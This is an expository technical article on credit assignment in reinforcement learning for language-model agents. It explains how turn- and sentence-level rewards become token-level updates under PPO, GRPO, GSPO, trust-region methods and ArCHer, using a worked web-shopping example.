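# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language-model agents: from sentence-level rewards to token-level updates

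## What does an agent's training signal consist of?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well the attempt went. An algorithm then changes the system so that choices that led to high reward become more likely. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment that responds to it, such as a web shop, a code repository or a desktop computer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm can change only the probabilities of those tokens. The reward is usually a single number for the whole attempt, returned by a program that checks whether the agent bought the right item or fixed the bug. Credit assignment means deciding how much each token, or group of tokens, contributed to that number.

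Credit assignment was a problem long before language models. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to walk and attributed the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on reward. With language models, it is also not obvious what should count as an action.

### Tokens, sentences, turns and episodes

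The token is the smallest unit that a training signal might score. Tokens make up sentences, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A turn (some papers write "utterance") is one complete response of the model between two observations from its environment, and it may contain several pages of reasoning followed by one short command. An episode, or trajectory, is one attempt at a task from the first prompt to the final result. "Step" is a convenient word for any scored unit larger than a token and smaller than an episode.

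"Sentence-level" is ambiguous. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "sentence" in the ordinary sense. Its method divides a response's score among the sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "sequence-level" for training in which each action is a complete sequence, which it glosses as "sentence or turn". "Sentence-level" can therefore refer to one line of a proof or to a whole forty-line response. The two are easy to tell apart because the environment responds after a turn, whereas the model just keeps writing after a sentence of reasoning.

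### Two nested decision processes

The standard formal description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's work as two of these processes, one inside the other.

In the outer process, the state is the interaction history and an action is a whole turn. The environment replies to the turn, and the reply becomes part of the history. In the inner process, the state is that history plus whatever the model has already written in the current turn. An action is one token, which is added to the state. The inner process ends when the model emits an end-of-turn marker, and the outer process then resumes. *ATPO* (2026), which concerns medical dialogue, keeps this construction and calls the turns macro-actions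 and the tokens micro-actions.

Appending a token has only one possible result, but a turn sent to a web server can meet a timeout, a changed page or an unexpected search result. The agent also can't see much of what determines the reply. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, therefore treats the outer, turn-level process as partially observed. For example, the agent sees the results of a database query but not the database itself.

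Some notation helps. Let an episode have $K$ turns, let $H_k$ be the history before turn $k$, and let turn $k$ consist of the tokens $y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,L_k}$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, with $\theta$ standing for its weights. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y_{k,1},\dots,y_{k,L_k} \mid H_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{L_k} \pi_\theta(y_{k,j} \mid H_k, y_{k,1},\dots,y_{k,j-1}).$$

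The turn-level and token-level processes describe the same model's behavior. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that both descriptions give every episode the same probability and the same total reward, as long as future reward is not discounted. Choosing turns or tokens as the unit therefore changes how an algorithm estimates and distributes credit, but not the goal of training.

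Much training code treats the episode as one long string of token actions instead of nesting the processes. It masks the environment's text so that the model is trained only on words it wrote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this makes future reward harder to predict because it mixes two kinds of transition. The state usually grows by one token, but at the end of a turn it grows by a block of text from the environment.

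### Reward, value and advantage

The example of a web-shopping agent that has to buy a black queen-sized bed illustrates the remaining definitions. The setting comes from Zhou and colleagues, who use such an agent to illustrate their two processes, but the numbers are invented. The agent enters a search query in its first turn (6 tokens), opens one of the listings in its second (4 tokens), and places the order in its third (3 tokens). It buys the right bed and earns a reward of 1. A wrong purchase would have earned 0.

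This is an outcome-only reward, meaning that the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode and none for the earlier steps. In the outer process the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. In the inner one, the usual convention assigns 1 to the thirteenth and last token and 0 to the other twelve. In practice, the training signal often also includes a small penalty on every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the standard version, $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty is computed for each token, but it doesn't measure whether the task went well.

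The **return** from moment $t$ is all the reward still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The **discount** $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that are further in the future. With $\gamma = 1$, every turn of the shopping episode has a return of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ applied once per turn, the first turn's return falls to 0.81. In their work on walking robots, Schulman and colleagues treated the discount as a setting that reduces noise in the training signal but adds some systematic error, rather than as part of the task. The calculations below use $\gamma = 1$.

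The **value** of a state is the return the policy gets from there on average, and the **action value** is the same average once the next action is fixed:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

When the only reward is 1 for success, a value is the probability of success. The exact values are unknown, so many algorithms train a second model, the **critic**, to predict them. Suppose the critic's values before the three shopping turns are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The critic initially predicts a 40% chance of success. Its prediction rises to 70% after the search turns up good results, then falls to 60% after the agent opens a poorly chosen listing.

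The **advantage** is the difference between the two quantities,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and it measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average from the same point. Averaged over the policy's own choices it is zero. It can be negative in an episode that ends well, which matters a good deal in what follows.

A critic gives a quick estimate of the advantage through the **temporal-difference error**, or TD error:

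$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. For the shopping turns, the TD errors are $0.7 - 0.4 = +0.3$, $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$, and $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$. If the critic were exact, the TD error would equal the advantage on average, but a real critic's mistakes cause errors in the credit.

**Generalized advantage estimation** (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits the damage by also looking at later TD errors:

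$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The decay factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate TD error counts, so the estimate has little noise but relies entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. An inaccurate critic then no longer biases the update, but the estimate is affected by all the randomness in the rest of the episode. In the shopping example, the three turns have advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4 at $\lambda = 0$, and +0.6, +0.3 and +0.4 at $\lambda = 1$. The weak second turn's advantage becomes positive once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25 because a successful purchase followed it, so even with a critic, a bad turn in a successful episode can get positive credit.

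### PPO and GRPO

Both of the algorithms that dominate this literature are policy-gradient methods: they raise or lower the probability of each sampled choice in proportion to its credit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to get several rounds of updates out of each batch of episodes without letting the policy run too far from the one that produced them. For every action the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho_t$ between its probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximizes

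$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 no longer increases the objective. Because of the minimum, this limit is one-sided, and an update that has pushed the probability the wrong way still incurs the full penalty. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. PPO usually computes advantages from a critic's value estimates using GAE. In language-model training, each token normally counts as an action, so each token gets its own advantage.

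That critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* notes that it may also be hard to make the critic accurate at every token, since only the last token normally receives a score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the same paper introduced, drops the critic. It samples several attempts at one prompt (64 per question in the original experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives the result to every token of the attempt as its advantage. Giving all the tokens of a unit the same advantage is called broadcasting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dropping the critic saves the memory needed for one full set of model weights. However, GRPO needs many more samples per prompt,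 because an attempt's credit now depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version of GRPO that rewards intermediate steps. A process reward model, trained to score those steps, supplies a reward at the end of each one, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later ones.

### What outcome-only credit does to the shopping episode

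Suppose GRPO samples five shopping attempts and two of them succeed. The average reward is 0.4, which matches the critic's value at the start. GRPO subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so each success gets $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$ and each failure gets −0.4. All 13 tokens of the successful episode receive the same +0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation would then raise this to about +1.22 for every token.

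| Turn | Tokens | Value before | Value after | Change | Outcome-only credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 2. Open a listing | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| 3. Order | 3 | 0.6 | 1 (the reward) | +0.4 | +0.6 |

The three changes add up to exactly 0.6, so the outcome-only figure is correct for the episode as a whole. But it wrongly reinforces the second turn, which lowered the expected result, as much as the search that saved the attempt from failing.

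Outcome-only training gives the right signal on average, but the signal from each attempt is noisy. An attempt receives a credit of +0.6 if it succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. Among many attempts that reach the same point, where the chance of success is 0.7, those that open the weak listing succeed 60% of the time, so their average credit is $0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = +0.20$. The average over all the listings the policy might open is +0.30. The difference of −0.1 is the weak listing's true advantage, and the shared +0.30 cancels on average in a plain policy-gradient update. But it takes about two dozen attempts with that same second turn to reduce the standard error to 0.1, which is as large as the difference.

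Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without discounting, group-relative credit gives unbiased updates when combined with the plain policy gradient. When it is combined with PPO's clipping, as in GRPO, the offset between the value at the current point and the value at the start (0.3 at the second shopping turn, 0.2 at the third) no longer cancels in general, so steady improvement is no longer guaranteed. They also find that dividing by the group's spread introduces another bias. Their corresponding guarantee for PPO with a critic assumes that the critic is perfect, so the theory does not show which algorithm is better in practice.

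*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into two questions: which responses helped achieve the outcome, and which tokens mattered within each response. In the shopping episode, the first question is whether the search deserves more credit than the choice of listing. The second is whether the word "black" mattered more than a bracket in the search query. The three critic values in the table are relevant only to the first question.

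Some evidence suggests that most of the signal lies in differences between turns. Ren and colleagues examined a critic's token-by-token value predictions in 2,048 episodes from the training of one search agent. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in predicted value, and changes within turns accounted for the rest. This result comes from one agent and one critic, and the critic's predictions may not match the true values.

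How hard each question is depends on the length of the episode. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text), WebShop (simulated shopping) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
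| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

The mathematics tasks have only one turn, so credit has to be divided among sentences or tokens of reasoning. For software tasks in one SWE-bench set-up, Zhang cites averages of 64 turns and about 131,000 tokens. Credit then has to be divided both among turns and within them, but an outcome-only reward provides just one number for the whole episode. Zhang cautions against calculating difficulty from length alone, since the noise in the updates also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in an episode relate to one another.

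## Why must a reward for a sentence become updates to single tokens?

Whatever unit of text a designer rewards, the update applies to single tokens because a language model has no output for anything larger. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. It could not do the same for whole sentences, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ sequences of length $L$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible twenty-token sequences.

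Training also can't trace the reward back through the sampled text to the weights. Neural-network training ordinarily relies on the gradient, which measures how the result would change if each weight changed very slightly. But such a change either leaves the sampled sentence unchanged or replaces one word with another. The reward therefore stays constant except for occasional jumps as the weights change, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

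### From a sentence's advantage to its tokens

Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of the text instead of the text itself. Let $y$ be a sentence with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, let $x$ be everything before it, and let $R(y)$ be its reward. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

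The right-hand side is an average over sentences that the model itself writes, so a handful of samples is enough to estimate it. The sentence's probability is a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. With the advantage $A$ in place of the raw reward, one sampled sentence therefore contributes

$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = A \sum_{j=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

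Treating the sentence as a single action means that its advantage multiplies every token's gradient. This is called broadcasting, and it doesn't require assuming that every token helped equally.

Tokens that receive equal credit also don't change equally. The update raises the score of the token the model wrote in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that token already had. If the credit is +0.6 and the word "black" had probability 0.2, the gradient on its score is 0.48. For a closing bracket with probability 0.99, it is 0.006. Broadcasting therefore has the largest effect on the written tokens that had the lowest probability, whether or not they affected the outcome.

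### Unbiased but noisy

As the shopping episode illustrated, broadcasting gives the right signal on average for fresh samples, meaning text written by the same policy that the update is about to change. A token's action value, given the prefix before it, is the average reward over all the ways the response could continue after it. The reward from a single response is therefore an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the action value of each token in that response.

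Suppose the shopping agent is equally likely to write "bed" or "beds" and has a 0.9 chance of success with either word. The correct update is zero, but any single success reinforces whichever word the agent wrote. A long response can contain thousands of such choices.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. Let $s$ be the prefix and $b(s)$ any number that depends only on the prefix. Its average effect on the update is

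$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible next tokens $v$ always add up to 1. In the "bed" example, the noise is proportional to the average squared credit. That average is 0.90 with the raw reward, 0.34 with the starting success rate of 0.4 as the baseline, and 0.09 with the prefix's own success rate of 0.9. This is the statistical case for a critic. A baseline that depends on the chosen token, or on anything after it, has no such guarantee.

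### What changes when training reuses samples

The policy being updated rarely matches the one that generated the samples exactly. Generating long responses is slow, so trainers usually collect a large batch and split it into several updates. From the second update onward, the samples come from an older version of the policy. Many systems also use separate programs for generation and training, which assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

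The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the token ratios $\rho_t$. The correction is exact, but the ratio becomes very noisy as responses get longer. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate its variance as $e^{t\sigma^2} - 1$ after $t$ tokens, assuming that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the variance is 0.65 after 200 tokens and 147 after 2,000.

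PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a December 2025 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain when this is legitimate. Write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. Multiplying out the product gives

$$\prod_t (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \text{terms such as } \delta_1\delta_2.$$

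If every $\delta_t$ is small, the terms that multiply two or more of them are negligible. The remaining terms have the same gradient as a sum of token ratios, each multiplied by the response's reward. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sentence-level one, and it is accurate only while the two policies stay close.

For long text, the approximation is accurate only if the two policies are very close. If 200 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, which is too small a change for PPO's usual clipping to affect, the exact weight is $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$, but the approximation gives $1 + 200 \times 0.01 = 3$. With ratios of 1.001, the two weights would be 1.22 and 1.20. The gap in the 1.01 example is wider in the gradient, where the exact method multiplies every token's term by 7.3 and the token-level objective multiplies it by 1.01. Real ratios fall on both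 sides of 1 and partly cancel, so a typical response of that length would have a smaller error. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact remainder, which is 4.3 in the 1.01 example and combines each token's shift with the accumulated shift of all the tokens after it.

### The Qwen team's stability experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the approximation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0, and measured accuracy on 90 competition problems. To enlarge the mismatch between the generation and training programs, they ran generation at lower numerical precision. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

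With one update per batch, the simplest method did best. It was a policy gradient with a group-average baseline and token ratios to correct for the mismatch. Removing the ratios made training collapse quickly. Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered accuracy. The authors conclude that only objectives that preserve the first-order approximation improve both stability and performance. The length result fits the performance claim better than the stability claim, since dividing by length broke the approximation without making training collapse.

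They then split each batch into two, four or eight updates. This added a problem specific to models with experts, because a small change in weights can send a token to different experts and sharply change its probability. Routing Replay prevents this by reusing the choice of experts recorded earlier. With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either clipping or Routing Replay was missing. Runs that stayed stable reached similar peak accuracy regardless of the number of updates per batch.

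Qi and colleagues got a less favorable result for the same recipe. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. The Qwen team's clipped algorithm, MiniRL, collapsed. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its clipping, which compares the new policy with probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those the generation program used. When they switched their own stable method to the recomputed probabilities, it collapsed too.

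### Ratios for whole responses and for blocks

Another approach is to apply the correction to the same unit that earns the reward. In July 2025, Zheng, Liu and colleagues on the Qwen team did this in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), which they presented as a replacement for GRPO. They called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" because a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct a whole distribution. Token ratios are easier to justify under the first-order argument in the December paper.

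GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s(y) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{L} \rho_t\Big)^{1/L},$$

and applies it to every token in the response. In the 200-token example it is 1.01, the same as each token's own ratio, so the weights don't change at all. The clipping does. The GSPO experiments stopped rewarding increases once the mean ratio exceeded 1.0004, whereas the GRPO baseline allowed token ratios up to 1.27. If the example response had a positive advantage, GSPO would discard all 200 tokens and GRPO would keep them all.

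In tests on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores with the same compute. It also trained stably without Routing Replay, even though about 10% of the active experts changed after each update. Those changes made single-token ratios swing widely but affected the probability of the whole response much less.

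The gains may come from the clipping alone. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with and without its sequence ratio on a model of the same type, and the learning curves mostly overlap. The geometric mean isn't an exact correction either. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that the exponent $1/L$ introduces a bias that depends on length.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose a middle course called CTPO. Token $t$ gets the product of the ratios up to and including its own, because later ratios average to 1 and add only noise. They prove that this is unbiased when each token has its own true advantage. In their experiments they broadcast the outcome instead, and the proof doesn't fully cover that case, since the old policy still wrote the rest of the response. CTPO also widens the clipping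 range in proportion to roughly $\sqrt{t}$, to match the natural spread of the product. The tests used competition mathematics with up to five turns of running code:

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.8% |

With a fixed clipping range, CTPO scored 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO, so most of its advantage there came from the clipping rule rather than the more accurate ratio. Cai and colleagues also use the prefix, but they take a geometric mean of its ratios and tighten the clipping range as the prefix grows. They report average relative improvements over GRPO of up to 48% in mathematics and 12% in coding. Their method stayed stable as responses lengthened, while GRPO and GSPO collapsed.

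A block of tokens is another intermediate unit. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that one decision, such as defining a variable, often takes several tokens. Its method, MPO, computes a ratio over $K$ consecutive tokens. Simply multiplying the token ratios was too noisy and triggered too much clipping, so MPO uses a weighted geometric mean that favors the nearest tokens. On the HumanEval programming test, MPO scored 84.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 80.5% for PPO and 81.7% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a 1-billion-parameter model, its lead over DAPO was 0.7 points, or about one of the test's 164 problems. The blocks have a fixed length, regardless of where a sentence or equation ends. In the best-scoring setting on the MATH benchmark, $K = 5$, the first token carries about 82%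 of the weight, so the results provide little evidence on whether treating a complete reasoning step as one action would work.

### Masks and trust regions

The remaining alternatives keep the approximation but try to stay where it is accurate by limiting how far the new policy may move from the one that generated the samples. This limit is called a trust region. PPO's clipping is a rough version of it, and Qi and colleagues argue that clipping restricts the wrong tokens. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a new-to-old ratio of 100, which PPO clips, although hardly any probability has moved. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves far more probability, but the ratio is 0.81, which a typical clipping range allows.

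DPPO blocks an update that pushes the policy further away once the estimated difference between the two distributions is too large. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Across five large training configurations, DPPO learned faster and more stably than a GRPO baseline. The collapses in the 1.5-billion-parameter test were traced to at most 0.5% of updates. These updates were in responses with negative credit and had cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking them was enough to stabilize training.

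Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, go further and discard the whole response if any token crosses the limit. The classical bound on the approximation's error grows with the square of the response's length. For 4,096 tokens and a small divergence at each token, it is 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2. Even a bound of 4.1 guarantees progress only if the approximate objective improves by more than four times the maximum reward.

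The practical results are more encouraging than the guarantee. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, PPO's clipping made the mismatch worse, while masking whole responses kept it bounded and accuracy kept improving. However, masking is biased against long responses, because they have more tokens that could cross the limit. The proposed length-adjusted versions are meant to remove this bias.

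### How averaging changes a turn's weight

Even with accurate credit and fresh samples, one line of training code can change how much a turn counts. The code has to combine the terms for all the tokens into a single loss. In the shopping episode, the three turns have credits of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4 and lengths of 6, 4 and 3 tokens:

| Turn | Tokens | Credit per token | Token terms summed | Averaged over all 13 tokens | Averaged within the turn |
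|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 6 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.14 | +0.3 |
| 2. Open a listing | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| 3. Order | 3 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.09 | +0.4 |

Summing gives the search the most credit, and averaging over the whole episode keeps the same proportions. Averaging within each turn gives the order the most credit instead. How the model changes depends on both this credit and the tokens' gradients, which can reinforce or cancel one another.

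The sum looks biased toward long turns, but it is what the derivation requires: a turn's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by length introduces the bias. *TSBPO* (2026) gives a minimal example with two possible responses, one token and two tokens long, that both earn a reward of 0. With a positive baseline $b$, both get an advantage of $-b$. Neither is better, and the summed update is zero on average. If $q$ is the probability of the longer response, dividing by length leaves an average update of

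$$b\,\nabla_\theta q - \tfrac{b}{2}\,\nabla_\theta q = \tfrac{b}{2}\,\nabla_\theta q,$$

which raises $q$. Training then favors the longer failure because its penalty is half as strong.

GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens in each response and then across responses, so each token's weight is divided by the length of its response. A token in a successful 130-token response gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a successful 13-token response with the same advantage. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of agent training, notes that this reinforces short successes more strongly and penalizes long failures less. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which studies a model that chooses between brief and extended reasoning, instead averages over all tokens in the group. Dividing by response length would give the weakest per-token updates to the extended mode, which handles the hardest problems.

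Averaging over all tokens also has a drawback, because long responses can dominate a batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that sets the averaging. One drifted toward concise answers and the other toward rambling. Agent training involves the same choice for turns within an episode. For example, FACTOR averages the loss within each action, while Turn-PPO applies clipping to whole turns.

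## How do two-level methods pass credit from turns to tokens?

The shopping agent's turn credits of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4 came from a made-up critic. A real agent has to learn its critic from experience and then use it to change token probabilities. Two-level methods use a separate algorithm for each of these problems. One estimates how much each turn contributed to the result, and the other trains the tokens within a turn as if that estimate were an ordinary reward for a single response. Zhang's survey credits ArCHer, from early 2024, with pioneering this design for language-model agents.

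Earlier methods worked with either tokens or turns alone, and both choices caused problems. If each token is an action, a critic that learns from its own next prediction passes information about a reward back one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues, who developed ArCHer, report that ILQL, a token-level method, took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, while imitating the best episodes took less than a day. If each turn is an action, the information moves back faster, but these methods usually then choose the highest-valued action, and there are far too many possible turns to compare. Earlier turn-level methods chose among a few candidates written by a frozen model, which limited how much the agent could improve.

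### A critic that learns from old episodes

ArCHer keeps a replay buffer, a store of everything the agent has done so far. Each record holds the history $H$ before a turn, the turn $a$, the reward $r$, and the next history $H'$. Two models learn from these records. One predicts the action value $Q(H,a)$ of a turn, and the other predicts the value $V(H)$ of a history. Their losses are

$$L_Q = \big(Q(H,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(H')\big)^2, \qquad L_V = \big(V(H) - \bar Q(H,\tilde a)\big)^2,$$

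where $\tilde a$ is a new turn that the current policy writes after the stored history $H$. The first loss pulls $Q$ toward the reward received plus the predicted value of what came next. The second pulls $V$ toward the average of $Q$ over the turns that the agent would write now.

The bars mark target networks, which are delayed copies of the two models. After every critic update, each copy moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the current version:

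$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\theta + \tau\,\theta.$$

Without the delay, an error in $V$ could raise $Q$, which would raise $V$ again, and so on. ArCHer also trains two pairs of $Q$ and $V$ and uses the smaller predictions to calculate advantages, because such critics tend to overestimate.

The critic can learn from old records because the shop's response to a given turn doesn't depend on which version of the agent wrote it. The agent's current behavior affects only what happens afterwards, which is captured by $V(H')$, and the second loss keeps that estimate up to date. The token policy, or actor, can't reuse old records as easily, because a policy gradient needs either fresh samples or noisy ratio corrections.

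ArCHer takes a stored history, has the current model write a new turn, and estimates that turn's value with $Q$, without sending the turn to the environment. In most of the experiments, each iteration collected 128 episodes, then made 50 updates to the critic and 3 to the actor. For the first 10 or 20 iterations, only the critic learned, so that the actor would not start by learning from random scores.

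This saves a lot of interaction, but the actor depends on the critic's estimates for untried turns. If $Q$ overrates a strange search query, training makes that query more likely, and the error shows up only when the agent sends the query in a later episode. The stored histories also come from older policies, so some updates are for situations the current agent would rarely reach.

Two tests support the choice of critic. In a city-guessing game, a buffer with only the latest 48 episodes made learning unstable, and larger buffers fixed this. In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on the actual return of each stored episode instead of on its own prediction for the next turn. Learning was faster at first but then became unreliable. A stored return depends on how the policy at the time played the rest of the episode, so it goes out of date as the agent improves.

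There is also a theoretical argument for scoring turns instead of tokens. Zhou and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error in the estimated advantages, and the bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so a token-level critic won't necessarily do worse on any particular task.

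### The shopping episode's turn advantages

Suppose that there is no discounting, that the shop always returns the same page for the same request, and that the critic has fitted its targets exactly. The value of each turn is then the reward plus the value of the next history:

$$Q(H_1,a_1) = 0 + 0.7, \qquad Q(H_2,a_2) = 0 + 0.6, \qquad Q(H_3,a_3) = 1.$$

Subtracting the values before the three turns (0.4, 0.7 and 0.6) gives advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, which match the TD errors. Their sum is

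$$(0.7 - 0.4) + (0.6 - 0.7) + (1 - 0.6) = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6.$$

The intermediate predictions cancel, so the total is the final reward minus the initial prediction, however many turns lie between them.

Real web servers are less predictable, which makes $Q$ a better basis for credit than the change in value seen in one episode. Suppose the search has an even chance of returning good results, worth 0.7, or a timeout, worth 0.3. After many such records, $Q$ converges to 0.5, so the search gets an advantage of only +0.1 even when the good results appear. The three advantages then add up to 0.4 instead of 0.6, because no turn gets credit for the 0.2 that came from luck.

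### From a turn's advantage to its tokens

ArCHer gives the actor a single reward, the turn's advantage, at the end-of-turn marker. With no discounting inside the turn, every token has the same return, so this is equivalent to broadcasting the advantage to every token in the turn. ArCHer updates the actor with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping.

If the actor writes the same search again, each of its six tokens gets +0.3. If it opens the same weak listing, each of that action's four tokens gets −0.1, even though the original episode succeeded. The token-level algorithm therefore solves the same problem as when training a model on single responses, with $Q$ and $V$ in place of a reward model.

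An optional third model reduces the noise in long turns. This token-level baseline, $\tilde V$, predicts the turn's advantage from the part already written, and token $j$ gets

$$A(H,\tilde a) - \tilde V(H, \tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_{j-1}).$$

For example, if the baseline predicts +0.25 after the words "black queen-sized", and the finished search earns +0.3, the next token gets only +0.05. The baseline depends only on earlier text, so it doesn't bias the update. It improved results by a large margin on the city-guessing game, where turns are longer and more varied than in the other tasks, but it requires another model and 60 more updates per iteration.

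Later methods differ in how much credit assignment they do within a turn. Turn-PPO works mainly with whole turns, while VETTA, from Chen and colleagues, has one critic with separate outputs for turn values and token values.

### ArCHer's hundredfold claim

The experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The actor was GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters, and the critic used RoBERTa-base, another small model from the same year. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks that models of this size could partly solve:

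| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detective Game | Investigates a murder in a text adventure | Points for milestones, up to 360 |
| Twenty Questions | Finds one of 157 hidden words with yes/no questions | −1 per turn until it guesses correctly |
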